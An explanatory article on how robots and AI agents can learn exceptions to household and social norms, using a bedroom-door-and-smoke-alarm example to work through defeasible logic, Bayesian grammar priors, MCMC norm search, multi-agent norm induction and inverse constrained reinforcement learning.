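# Learning exceptions to norms from corrections, demonstrations and observed violations

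## What is an exception to a norm, and what does a robot have to learn?

Norm learning is a branch of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how machines can learn the social rules of the people they work among. Almost all of the rules people follow in homes, hospitals and offices have exceptions. Visitors to a library should keep quiet, for example, but a visitor who sees smoke should shout. People seldom state these exceptions, so a robot has to infer them from what people do, allow, correct and complain about. The methods draw on Bayesian statistics, inverse reinforcement learning (working out someone's goals from their behaviour) and logics for rules with exceptions.

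### A closed door and a smoke alarm

A household has a service robot and the rule "do not open a closed bedroom door". One evening the smoke alarm goes off, and Mara, who lives there, tells the robot to go in, which it does. What it should do at the next closed door depends on how far it generalizes from that one instruction.

The door rule is a norm. A norm is a rule, shared by a group or household, that forbids, requires or permits an action in some situations. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more strictly, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that each other follow it. This demand separates norms from habits. People insist that others queue at a counter, but not that they put milk in their coffee, even though many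 do. Leaving bedroom doors alone would be only a habit if Mara's family didn't demand it of each other.

Context means the features of a situation that affect which norms apply, such as the place, the people present, the time or an alarm. Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, uses nearly the same household rule, a "bedroom privacy" norm that keeps a robot out of the bedroom. Each norm in that framework has an activation condition and a deactivation condition, and constrains the robot only while active. The same task in the same room can activate different norms depending on whether the person there is the owner, a guest or a stranger.

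An exception is a set of situations in which a norm that otherwise holds does not apply. Its override condition is the feature or combination of features that makes the exception apply, here presumably the alarm. Its scope is the set of situations that the exception or permission covers. Mara's instruction leaves unclear whether the scope is this bedroom or all bedrooms, and tonight only or every alarm. A robot can store an exception as a narrower context with its own norm. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) gives a nurse-assistant robot the norm "when in a patient's room, be quiet" and later adds "when in a patient's room and the patient asks a question, answer". The two norms seem to contradict each other but don't, because the second applies to a more specific context.

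Permission needs more care than it first appears to. Whatever no rule forbids is permitted in a weak sense. A strong permission cancels a prohibition or obligation in stated cases, and that is the kind the robot needs for the alarm. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, show what goes wrong when a rule-writer treats an exception as one more duty. Suppose a norm forbids U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign allows them, and someone encodes the exception as "at a light with the sign, make a U-turn". If this rule outranks the ban, drivers at the sign have to turn round. If the ranking is unknown, the two rules block each other, and the U-turn is permitted only in the weak sense that no prohibition follows. One remedy is a "defeater", a rule that can block a conclusion without establishing one. For the door, the pair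 would look like this:

- closed bedroom door ⇒ do not open it
- closed bedroom door and smoke alarm ⇝ blocks "do not open it"

While the alarm sounds, the robot may open the door, but it breaks no rule by staying outside. Mara's "go in" was an order that night, but it establishes at most a permission for other nights.

### Why nobody hands the robot a list

The psychology of norms suggests that residents can't write down all their rules, with the exceptions, before the robot arrives. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions (norms to do something) applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers applied to only one scene. A list would therefore have to grow with almost every new setting.

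The door rule is a prohibition, though, and prohibitions are less specific to context than prescriptions. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of public places and had them type the norms that came to mind. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each scene, 87.5% were unique to that scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions. People also produced fewer prohibitions, about five per scene compared with more than six prescriptions. In a further experiment, participants judged candidate norms one at a time and were worse at telling which scene a prohibition belonged to. They accepted 95% of the prescriptions that belonged to the pictured scene and 51% of those borrowed from other scenes; for prohibitions, the figures were 83% and 68%. None of the eight scenes was a private home, so the exact percentages can't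 be assumed to hold for a bedroom door.

Malle and colleagues favour the explanation that prescriptions guide action and come to mind when someone enters a place, while prohibitions come to mind when someone considers the forbidden act. Beaches, for example, have no signs prohibiting murder. If the explanation is right, Mara could easily leave out the bedroom door when asked for the house rules on the first day, and she would be even less likely to think of the smoke alarm.

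Instruction poses other obstacles. Malle and colleagues point out that people rarely state norms aloud or post them on signs, and that an instruction never fully specifies its context or action. A robot with the rule "if C, then A" still has to recognise C when it occurs. Krishnamoorthy considers it impossible to elicit every situation in advance. Both therefore propose that robots learn on the job. Malle and colleagues recommend that designers install a starting set of norms, which the robot then revises through instruction, observation, people's disapproval and its own questions.

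### Five explanations of one opened door

A robot that learns on the job learns from incidents, and a single incident can support very different lessons. Suppose the robot is in the hallway while the smoke alarm is sounding, and sees Mara's brother Tom open a closed bedroom door and walk in. There are at least five possible explanations for what Tom did.

| Explanation | What is true in the household | May the robot enter when the alarm is silent? | May it enter when the alarm sounds? |
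|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | The rule holds except during an alarm | No | Yes |
| Violation | The rule holds during alarms too, and Tom broke it to fetch a charger | No | No |
| Excused mistake | The rule holds during alarms too, and Tom took the door for the linen cupboard | No | No |
| Repeal | The household dropped the rule last week | Yes | Yes |
| No norm | Nobody ever demanded that people leave closed doors alone | Yes | Yes |

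A violation here is an act that breaks a norm when no exception applies. The encyclopedia article *Justification* describes how criminal law sorts such cases, by asking in order whether the act violated a valid norm, whether the violation was justified, and whether the actor is personally accountable. Its companion article, *Excuse*, adds that neither an act outside the scope of the law nor a justified violation needs an excuse. A lawyer might call entry during a fire a justified violation, but here it counts as an exception because the norm does not apply. The order of the questions matters to a learner because an excuse implies that the rule applied. If the family forgives Tom for confusing two doors, the robot should treat their forgiveness as evidence that the rule exists, not as permission.

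Exceptions are harder to distinguish from repeals, since in both cases someone relaxes an existing rule. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) treats this as a problem about statements made over time. When a speaker's later statement conflicts with an earlier one, either the speaker changed their mind or the listener inferred too much from the earlier statement. In Olson's rules for prohibitions, the scope of the later statement determines how much of the earlier one still applies. If we apply these rules to the household, "you may open closed bedroom doors" cancels the prohibition in every situation. Adding "while the alarm is sounding" limits the cancellation to situations that include the alarm. Mara's "go in" included no such condition, so the robot has to infer one.

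A robot should behave the same way today whether a norm was repealed or never existed, but it should treat its past observations differently. If the norm was repealed, last month's observations were sound but are now out of date. If it never existed, the robot misread them, probably by mistaking a habit for a rule. Krishnamoorthy's framework has separate status labels for norms that are active, violated, deactivated or revoked. It has none for excuses, which is reasonable because an excuse changes what people may hold against Tom but doesn't change the norm.

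### What each kind of evidence can reveal

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions by someone whose behaviour the robot learns from. It can show in which contexts people open doors, but it is poor evidence about prohibitions because, as Malle and colleagues note, a person who complies with one usually does nothing visible. It helps a little if the person takes a slow or awkward option when an easy one was available, because that person is probably following a norm, like people who wait in line for ice cream on a hot day.

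A correction is an intervention, in words or by touch, that changes what the robot is doing or was about to do. The robot can tell from it that something was wrong at that moment, but not what was wrong. In their plan for the nurse robot, Malle and colleagues distinguish between correcting the context ("we aren't in the patient room"), adding a missing norm, and changing how much a norm weighs against others.

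A spoken permission is the most direct evidence that a prohibition gives way, though it rarely includes the override condition or the scope.

Blame after a violation shows that a norm was in force and that the occasion was not an exception. Blame is a form of sanction, which is an observable reaction to an act, such as a rebuke or a penalty. The absence of a reaction to a similar act is much weaker evidence, because the act may have been an exception, the norm may have been repealed, the person may have had an excuse, or a witness may have chosen not to comment. Malle and colleagues also point out that communities that keep their norms well express disapproval less often, so a robot in a well-behaved household has fewer chances to learn from blame.

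### Putting numbers on the explanations

To weigh explanations against each other, most of the methods start from a model of how people act. The standard one is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the door is closed, the alarm is on), actions (open the door, leave it), the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward, a number for how good each step is. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy collects the most reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less. Krishnamoorthy brings norms in by addition:

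reward = reward for the task + penalty for breaking an active norm

where the penalty is a negative number. Malle and colleagues also want costs for violations and no rewards for compliance, because a robot complies with countless prohibitions at every moment and would earn points for all of them.

To put invented numbers on the door example, suppose looking into the room is worth 2.2 points to a resident, whether to check for a sleeper during an alarm or to fetch a charger on an ordinary day. Breaking the rule subtracts 4.4 points, and leaving the door closed is worth 0. Opening the door is then worth 2.2 points when the rule does not apply and 2.2 − 4.4 = −2.2 points when it does.

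People do not always choose the better action. Researchers commonly assume that they usually do, and that bad choices become rarer as they become worse. The usual formula is

probability of an action = e^(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Raising it to any power, even a negative one, gives a positive number, so the results can be used as shares of a whole. The number β (beta) sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0, both choices are equally likely. At β = 1, e^2.2 is about 9 and e^0 is 1, so a resident opens the door in 9 out of 10 cases where the rule does not bind and in 1 out of 10 where it does. At β = 2, the forbidden entry happens about once in 82 cases. This "noisy rational" model allows for violations and mistakes but cannot distinguish between them, so Tom's theft of a charger and his confusion about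 the cupboard both count as occasional poor choices.

Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the robot's earlier beliefs. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. The five explanations reduce to three hypotheses about the rule, since violation and mistake both leave it without an exception, and repeal and absence both leave no rule in force. With β = 1, Tom's entry during the alarm changes the robot's beliefs as follows.

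| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the entry | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with an alarm exception | 3/10 | 9/10 | 27/100 | 27/42, about 0.64 |
| Rule without exception | 6/10 | 1/10 | 6/100 | 6/42, about 0.14 |
| No rule in force | 1/10 | 9/10 | 9/100 | 9/42, about 0.21 |

The exception is now the most probable hypothesis, but it is still exactly three times as probable as "no rule", as it was before the entry, because both hypotheses predict the entry equally well. More entries during alarms would never change that ratio. The ratio would rise if, on an ordinary day, Tom wanted his charger and left the door closed. The likelihoods for that are 9/10, 9/10 and 1/10, and the posteriors become about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.03.

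This small calculation is an example of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the goals or rewards that would make observed behaviour sensible. It is called inverse because ordinary planning works in the other direction, from rewards to behaviour. The three hypotheses are three reward functions: one with the penalty switched off during alarms, one with the penalty always on, and one with no penalty. Practical systems search through far more reward functions than this.

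Malle and colleagues doubt that the method is enough by itself. Without further structure, it cannot distinguish an act that benefits the individual from one that benefits the community, or a norm that binds everybody from one that binds only some people. A robot that learned classroom rules by watching students and teachers together would infer that the teacher keeps violating them. Similarly, in the household, Mara opens the closed door of her own bedroom several times a day, and a learner whose states do not record whose room it is will take each entry as evidence that there is no rule.

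## How does Bayesian inference find a norm together with its exception?

The calculation about Tom started from three hypotheses that a person had written in advance, one of which already contained the alarm exception. Nobody can write such a list for a real house. One solution is to give the robot a small language for expressing norms and their exceptions, and let it build the hypotheses itself.

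### A grammar that can write exceptions

Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) take this approach in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*. Their language is a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building expressions step by step. Each step replaces a placeholder with something more specific, often chosen from several options with fixed probabilities. The prior probability of a finished expression is the product of the probabilities of all the choices made in building it.

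An expression in the grammar is either "no norm" or contains an obligation or a prohibition, with or without a permission. The permission is strong, so it acts as an exception. The prior assigns "no norm" a probability of 0.5, which is higher than that of any individual norm. It also gives short conditions a higher probability than long ones, and general terms such as "any colour" a higher probability than specific ones such as "red".

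A grammar for the bedroom door could be very small:

- With probability 0.5, write "no norm" and stop. Otherwise write "do not open a closed bedroom door".
- After the norm, stop with probability 0.8. Otherwise add "but you may while the smoke alarm is sounding".

This gives priors of 0.5 for no norm, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the norm without an exception, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the norm with the alarm exception. If the permission could have any one of ten equally likely override conditions, the norm with each particular exception would have a prior of 0.01.

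The idea of using a grammar as a prior comes from research on how people learn concepts. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) calculated priors for rules that sort objects by their features. A rule that mentioned one feature had a prior of 1.7 × 10⁻³, and a rule that combined four had a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, about 29,000 times lower. If the longer rule repeated one of its first three features instead of adding a fourth, its prior rose to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. In a household grammar of this kind, a second exception for the smoke alarm would therefore have a higher prior than an exception for a condition that no rule has mentioned yet.

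Because longer expressions have a lower prior, inference favours leaving out exceptions that have no effect. In one of Cranefield and Dhiman's examples, an obligation specifies where to put a blue triangular block after certain earlier moves, and a permission allows green triangular blocks in zone 1. The obligation never applied to green blocks, so the permission has nothing to cancel. The expressions with and without the permission predict the same behaviour, so every observation has the same likelihood under both. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, and the shorter expression remains more probable however much data is observed.

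By the same arithmetic, a real exception also stays less probable than no exception until somebody uses it. Before the smoke alarm has ever sounded, the door norm predicts the same behaviour with or without the alarm exception, so the version with the exception remains four times less probable.

### Ten quiet occasions and one alarm

Suppose the robot watches residents walk past a closed bedroom door. They go in with probability 0.05 (the slip rate) when the norm applies, and with probability 0.5 when it doesn't, because half the time they have no reason to go in. Nobody enters on ten ordinary occasions, and then somebody enters when the alarm sounds.

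| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of ten quiet occasions | Likelihood of entry during the alarm | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Norm without exception | 0.4 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 | 0.05 | 0.0120 | 0.28 |
| Norm with alarm exception | 0.1 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 | 0.5 | 0.0299 | 0.71 |

A second alarm with an entry raises the exception to about 0.95.

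The quiet occasions almost rule out "no norm", but they leave the norm without an exception four times as probable as the norm with one. Only the alarms can change these 1:4 odds for the exception. The probability that a resident enters during an alarm is 0.5 if the norm has the exception and 0.05 if it doesn't, so each entry multiplies the odds by ten, first to 10:4 and then to 100:4. An alarm during which nobody enters divides the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, because residents stay out half the time even when they may go in.

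A Bayesian learner automatically learns from occasions when no one is corrected, but current language models do this poorly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated community with a hidden norm, and watching other members comply hardly improved the agents' beliefs about the norm.

The posterior of 0.71 depends heavily on the two assumptions behind it, the prior and the slip rate.

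| Assumptions | Exception after one alarm with entry | After two |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Prior of 0.01 for the exception and 0.49 for the norm without it | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Slip rate of 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Slip rate of 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

In a household that often ignores its own rules, one more entry is weak evidence of an exception, and the robot would need to see entries during four alarms to give the exception a probability of 0.87. In a strict household, a single entry is nearly conclusive, which lets the robot learn quickly but can also mislead it. If the only person who went in was Tom, breaking the rule to fetch his charger, a robot that assumes a slip rate of 0.01 will still give the exception a probability of 0.92.

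Goodman and colleagues found the same trade-off between noise and complexity. They gave their model nine labelled examples that a one-feature rule could sort with two errors and a four-feature rule could sort with none. Each error multiplied a rule's likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, so raising b made the model less ready to treat an example as an outlier. The model favoured one-feature rules at b = 1, where the multiplier was about 0.37, and the four-feature rule at b = 6, where it was about 0.0025. Showing the model the same examples repeatedly had the same effect as raising b, because a recurring error is hard to dismiss as an accident.

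### Searching norms that nobody can list

With three hypotheses the robot can calculate every product. Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar lets conditions grow to any length, so its list of norms is infinite. They sample from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits expressions in proportion to their posteriors. The version for grammars comes from Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, who used it to find short programs that describe data such as airline passenger numbers. It works like this:

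1. Draw a first expression from the grammar.
2. Pick a random node in the expression, meaning one of the points where the grammar made a choice, and delete everything that grew from it.
3. Fill the gap with a new draw from the grammar.
4. Calculate r = (number of nodes in the old expression ÷ number in the new one) × (likelihood under the new expression ÷ likelihood under the old one).
5. Move to the new expression with probability r, or always if r is 1 or more. Otherwise keep the old one. Return to step 2.

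The prior doesn't appear in step 4 because the grammar in step 3 already produces probable clauses more often than improbable ones. Saad and colleagues prove that the distribution of the walk approaches the posterior as the walk gets longer.

In the door example, suppose the norm has three nodes without the alarm exception and five with it, and the robot has seen ten quiet occasions and one alarm with an entry. Adding the exception gives r = 3/5 × 10 = 6, so the walk always accepts it. Removing it gives r = 5/3 × 1/10 = 1/6. At each step, the walk adds the exception with probability 1/3 × 0.2 × 1 = 1/15 (it picks the right node, the grammar draws the permission, and the walk accepts the move). It removes the exception with probability 1/5 × 0.8 × 1/6 = 2/75. It therefore spends 2.5 times as long at the norm with the exception as at the norm without it, which matches the posteriors of 0.71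 and 0.28.

The robot can use all the expressions it sampled instead of choosing one. The share of these norms that allow entry during an alarm estimates the probability that the robot may go in. Saad and colleagues estimated a probability in the same way for the airline data. Of the 60 programs they sampled, 95% contained a repeating cycle, so they estimated a 95% probability that the data have one.

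Cranefield and Dhiman's one change to the algorithm was to multiply by 0.1 the prior of any expression that predicts the observations no better than "no norm" does, so that the walk spends less time on it. Often, such an expression predicts no better because it concerns something that never happens in the task. Other researchers have changed the proposals in step 3. In *Language and Experience* (2025), for instance, a language model influences which rules of an unfamiliar game the search tries.

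### A robot arm with one norm and one exception

Cranefield and Dhiman tested the search by having it watch a simulated robot arm clear five blocks from part of a table. The blocks differed in colour and shape, and the arm could put each of them in any of three zones. It followed an obligation with an exception:

- After putting a red block in zone 1, put the next block in zone 2.
- Square blocks may go in zone 3.

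So a square block that follows a red one into the zones has two permitted destinations, while any other block in that position has one. In some runs the arm ignored the norm altogether. The researchers raised the share of these runs from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05, ran three trials at each level, and assumed the observer knew the share. Each trial used ten random walks of 4,800 steps and discarded the first half of each.

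How much one run reveals about the exception depends on the share of runs in which the arm ignores norms. Suppose the arm puts a red block in zone 1 and then a square block in zone 3, and no other block falls under the obligation. If the arm is following the norm with its exception, the run has probability (1/3)⁴ × 1/2 = 1/162, because four blocks had three possible zones and the square one had two. If the obligation has no exception, the arm could only have produced this run by ignoring norms, in which case the run has probability (1/3)⁵ = 1/243. When the arm ignores norms in 5% of runs, the run is 29.5 times as probable with the exception as without it. When the share is 50%, the factor is only 2.5. If the square block goes to zone 2 instead, the evidence favours the norm without the exception, because it allows the block only in that zone.

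When the arm ignored the norm in at most a quarter of its runs, the method gave the highest posterior to the true norm, including the permission that serves as its exception, or to an equivalent expression. When the arm ignored the norm in about a quarter of its runs or more, "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior than the true norm.

This is encouraging, but it tests only one exception, and "equivalent" only means that two expressions allow the same moves with these five blocks. If the only green block is square, a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 is equivalent to a ban on putting any green block there. So the search could find an exception that fits all five blocks but has the wrong scope for a new block.

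Cranefield and Dhiman also measured how a robot would behave if it adopted the expression that the walks had visited most often, which was not always the one with the highest posterior. Precision is the share of runs under the adopted norm that comply with the true norm, and recall is the share of runs allowed by the true norm that the adopted norm also allows. Missing an exception makes the robot stricter than necessary, which lowers recall but not precision, while making the exception too broad lowers precision. Across all levels of noise, precision was between 0.77 and 0.98 and recall between 0.88 and 0.98.

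The precision figures are less impressive than they look, because the norm rarely restricts anything. If only one of the five blocks were red, a robot with no norm would comply in more than 80% of its runs.

The random walks also failed to converge. A standard statistic that compares separate walks should fall towards 1 as they get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The frequencies of the sampled norms were therefore not reliable estimates of their probabilities, although the walks did find the best expression. A robot would need longer walks to estimate how confident it should be in the alarm exception.

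The search has no clear advantage when a complete list of candidates is available. On a route-planning task with 1,932 possible norms, an earlier Bayesian method that updated every candidate reached 65% precision and 96% recall when travellers ignored the norms 1% of the time. The search reached 68% precision and 90% recall. When travellers ignored the norms 30% of the time, the search did worse on both measures.

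### Learning several norms at once

Cranefield and Dhiman's expressions hold at most one norm and one permission, but a household has many norms at once. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) studied a learner that has to infer a whole set of norms. Their norm-augmented Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents, each with its own rewards and its own beliefs about which norms the group shares. As in Krishnamoorthy's framework, breaking a norm lowers the reward, but here the agent weights each penalty by the probability it assigns to the norm.

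The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and plans around them while pursuing their own goals, so it can combine evidence from everyone it watches. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, found that people combine evidence in a similar way. Their 200 participants judged scenes in which someone left a tray on a restaurant table or dropped litter. After seeing the act, participants thought a norm against it was less likely, but more likely again if a bystander objected.

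Oldenburg and Tan simulated agents in a world with apple orchards, private land and a river that slows the apples' growth when polluted. Three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations. One prohibition barred them from taking apples from other agents' land, and one obligation required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer observed them for 300 steps. It started with 68 candidate norms, each with a prior probability of 0.05, and accepted a norm when its probability reached 0.95.

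The newcomer learned quickly. Earlier methods that learned from trial and error, without a model of how others plan, had needed millions of steps. But it also learned norms that nobody followed. These are the averages over 13 runs with all five norms active:

| Share of the 300 steps | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of the active norms that it accepted) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
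| Precision (share of the accepted norms that were active) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

By the end, the newcomer had accepted roughly thirteen norms, of which about four were real. More observation made this worse, because false norms accumulated faster than true ones. When only one norm was active, the final precision was 0.06.

One cause was that some situations never came up. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely became very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Similarly, a household robot that never saw anyone open a bedroom door during a thunderstorm could conclude that doing so is forbidden.

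The newcomer also made the opposite error, doubting an obligation that did exist. The farmer was required to pay a cleaner, but had to chase the cleaner around to do it and often failed. The newcomer's belief in the obligation remained at about 0.4, because with its model it could not distinguish a norm that is hard to keep from one that doesn't exist.

Other false norms came from overlapping candidates. The list contained rules for a river more than 30% polluted, more than 35%, more than 40% and so on, and behaviour that fits one of these rules often fits its neighbours. Once one rule accounts for the behaviour, an exact Bayesian learner has little reason to believe the others, an effect called explaining away. But such a learner has to compare sets of norms, and 68 candidates form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) reports the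 same obstacle for clinical rules. Oldenburg and Tan therefore used a mean-field approximation, which updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force.

Two overlapping door rules show what this does. Let the candidates be "do not open closed bedroom doors" and "do not open closed doors upstairs", each with a prior of 0.05, in a house where all the bedrooms are upstairs. Nobody enters on ten occasions, and the entry probabilities are the same as before. Updated separately, each rule reaches

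0.05 × 0.95¹⁰ ÷ (0.05 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.95 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.97

so the robot accepts both. An exact calculation compares four possibilities: neither rule, the bedroom rule alone, the upstairs rule alone, or both. It gives each rule a probability of about 0.51, and the chance that both hold is only 0.03. The robot should be almost certain that there is some rule, but it can't yet tell which one.

Separate updating also affects how a designer can represent an exception. A permission to enter during an alarm has no effect when it is the only norm in force, because there is no prohibition for it to cancel. The designer has to write the exception into the prohibition, as in "do not open a closed bedroom door when the alarm is silent". With the same prior of 0.05, this narrower rule and the unrestricted one both reach a probability of 0.97 after ten quiet occasions. One entry during an alarm lowers the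 unrestricted rule's probability to 0.76 and a second lowers it to 0.24, while the narrower rule's stays at 0.97. The approximation can therefore learn this exception, but until the first alarm the robot accepts both rules, so it will obey the unrestricted one and stay outside when the alarm sounds.

### Features missing from the hypotheses

None of Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidates contains a permission or an "unless", but some express exceptions indirectly. For example, the list includes "do not enter another agent's land" and also a narrower version that applies only where there is an apple, which in effect makes an exception for empty ground. But no prohibition on the list mentions an agent's role. If the group had allowed cleaners to cross private land on their way to the river, the newcomer could not have learned that exception. Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar has a similar limit. Its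 permissions can depend on a block's colour and shape and the zone where it goes, but not on the time or on who is present.

Bayesian inference cannot learn a hypothesis that its grammar cannot express, even with more data. Such a hypothesis has a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood, so the posterior is also zero.

If the robot's grammar has no word for the smoke alarm, what the robot learns depends on the other features in the grammar. Suppose the grammar allows an exception for evenings, with a prior of 0.1. Both alarms, when residents went in, were in the evening, as were four of the ten quiet occasions. The exception for evenings then gets a posterior of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for the norm without an exception, and the robot may start opening bedroom doors in the evening. Two more quiet evenings without an entry would lower the posterior of the evening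 exception to 0.33 and raise that of the norm without an exception to 0.63. The robot would then treat both alarm entries as slips and stay in the hallway at the next alarm.

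## What do demonstrations show about when a norm gives way?

The Bayesian examples so far assumed that residents who may open a door do so half the time. A robot that knows a resident's goal can calculate this rate instead of assuming it. Suppose Tom carries laundry from the landing to the utility room every day. The quicker route takes four steps and goes through Mara's bedroom, which has a closed door at each end. The hallway route takes six steps. Tom always takes the hallway, which suggests that something keeps him out of the bedroom. Working out which acts a demonstrator had to avoid, given a known or assumed goal, is called constraint inference.

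### A shortcut that nobody takes

Much of the later work builds on Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a Markov decision process with a known reward and look for the constraints missing from it. A constraint can rule out a state (being in the bedroom), an action (opening a door) or a feature that several states and actions share (passing a closed door). The probability of a demonstrated route ξ, given a set of constraints C, is

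P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) ÷ Z(C) if the route breaks no constraint in C, and 0 if it breaks one

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the route and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the routes that C allows. This is the noisy-rational formula again, applied to whole routes, with β folded into the reward. For several independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply.

The demonstrations and their rewards are given, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by making Z(C) smaller, which it does by ruling out high-reward routes that nobody took. If Tom loses one point per step, then without the constraint he would cut through the bedroom with probability e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88, and go round with probability 0.12. With the bedroom forbidden, he goes round with probability 1. Each laundry trip multiplies the odds in favour of the constraint by about 8.4, and three trips by about 590. Tom never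 goes through the attic either, but if that route takes twenty steps, forbidding it changes the likelihood by less than one part in a million.

Taken literally, the formula has an absurd best answer, which is to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time:

1. Calculate how often a demonstrator under the current constraints would visit each state, take each action and meet each feature at least once.
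2. Discard every candidate constraint that any demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate that rules out the most probability.
4. Return to step 1, and stop when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the predicted distribution of routes with the observed one. At their preferred threshold of 0.1, a new constraint has to rule out roughly a tenth of the remaining probability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same safeguard as a penalty on the size of the constraint set. The greedy procedure can miss the best combination of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two rounds rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and that the figure never falls below 63% however many rounds there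 are.

In a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the procedure found constraints of all three types. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the bottom right corner would make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it reproduced the observed routes closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned the reward from people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The procedure located the obstacle but also marked three clear patches of floor as forbidden.

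### One entry rules out the constraint

Now the smoke alarm sounds, and Tom goes into the bedroom. A hard constraint has a slip rate of zero, so this route has a probability of 0 under it. The product of the probabilities of all his demonstrations is then also 0, even if he has gone round a thousand times before. The Bayesian learner with a slip rate of 0.05 would only have divided the odds of the strict rule by ten. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that otherwise it may learn something less restrictive.

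The robot needs something less restrictive. If its states record whether the alarm is sounding, "in the bedroom with the alarm silent" and "in the bedroom with the alarm sounding" are separate states. Tom has visited only the second, so the robot can still forbid the first.

This gives the right answer partly by luck. Suppose the alarm sounds on one laundry trip in a thousand. Forbidding entry during alarms would then rule out less than 0.1% of the probability, far below the threshold, so the robot would have treated the bedroom as permitted during alarms even if Tom had stayed out. For the same reason, it would treat a thunderstorm, or any other rare circumstance, as an exception. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer made the reverse mistake of treating situations that never came up as forbidden.

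Recording the context in the state also greatly increases the number of states. Ten on-off features, such as whether the alarm is on, multiply it by 1,024. Researchers have instead tried making norms active only in certain contexts, giving norms weights, and writing them as logical rules that can override one another.

### Letting context switch norms on and off

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, keep the context out of the state. Their learner has one reward function for the task and one for each norm, all of which depend only on the state. An activation function, which is a small neural network, takes the state and the context and gives each reward function a score. The scores are never negative and add up to 1. The robot then plans with

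reward = sum of (score in this state and context × reward function of the state)

or, in a variant, with the highest-scoring reward function alone.

For the door norm, the reward function would put a penalty on bedroom doorways that is high on ordinary days and close to zero while the alarm sounds. That is a real exception, because the penalty disappears during an alarm and nothing has to outweigh it.

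The learner starts with arbitrary reward functions and scores and adjusts both in small steps along the gradient, the direction that makes the demonstrated actions more probable. For the reward functions, the gradient raises the value of the demonstrated action compared with the average alternative, and it changes a norm's reward function most in situations where that norm has a high score. For the activation function, it raises a norm's score if the norm's reward function gives the demonstrated action an above-average value, and lowers the score if the value is below average. When Mara walks into a bedroom during an alarm, the door norm's reward function gives her action a below-average value, so the norm's score for alarms falls.

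Guo and colleagues' method needs far less calculation than a standard learner that puts the context into the state. The standard learner has to plan over every combination of state and context, and the number of operations grows with the square of the number of combinations. Guo and colleagues plan over the states alone, once per norm. For a house with 100 locations, ten on-off context features and 20 norms, their method takes 20 × 100² operations for each available action instead of (100 × 1,024)², or about 52,000 times fewer.

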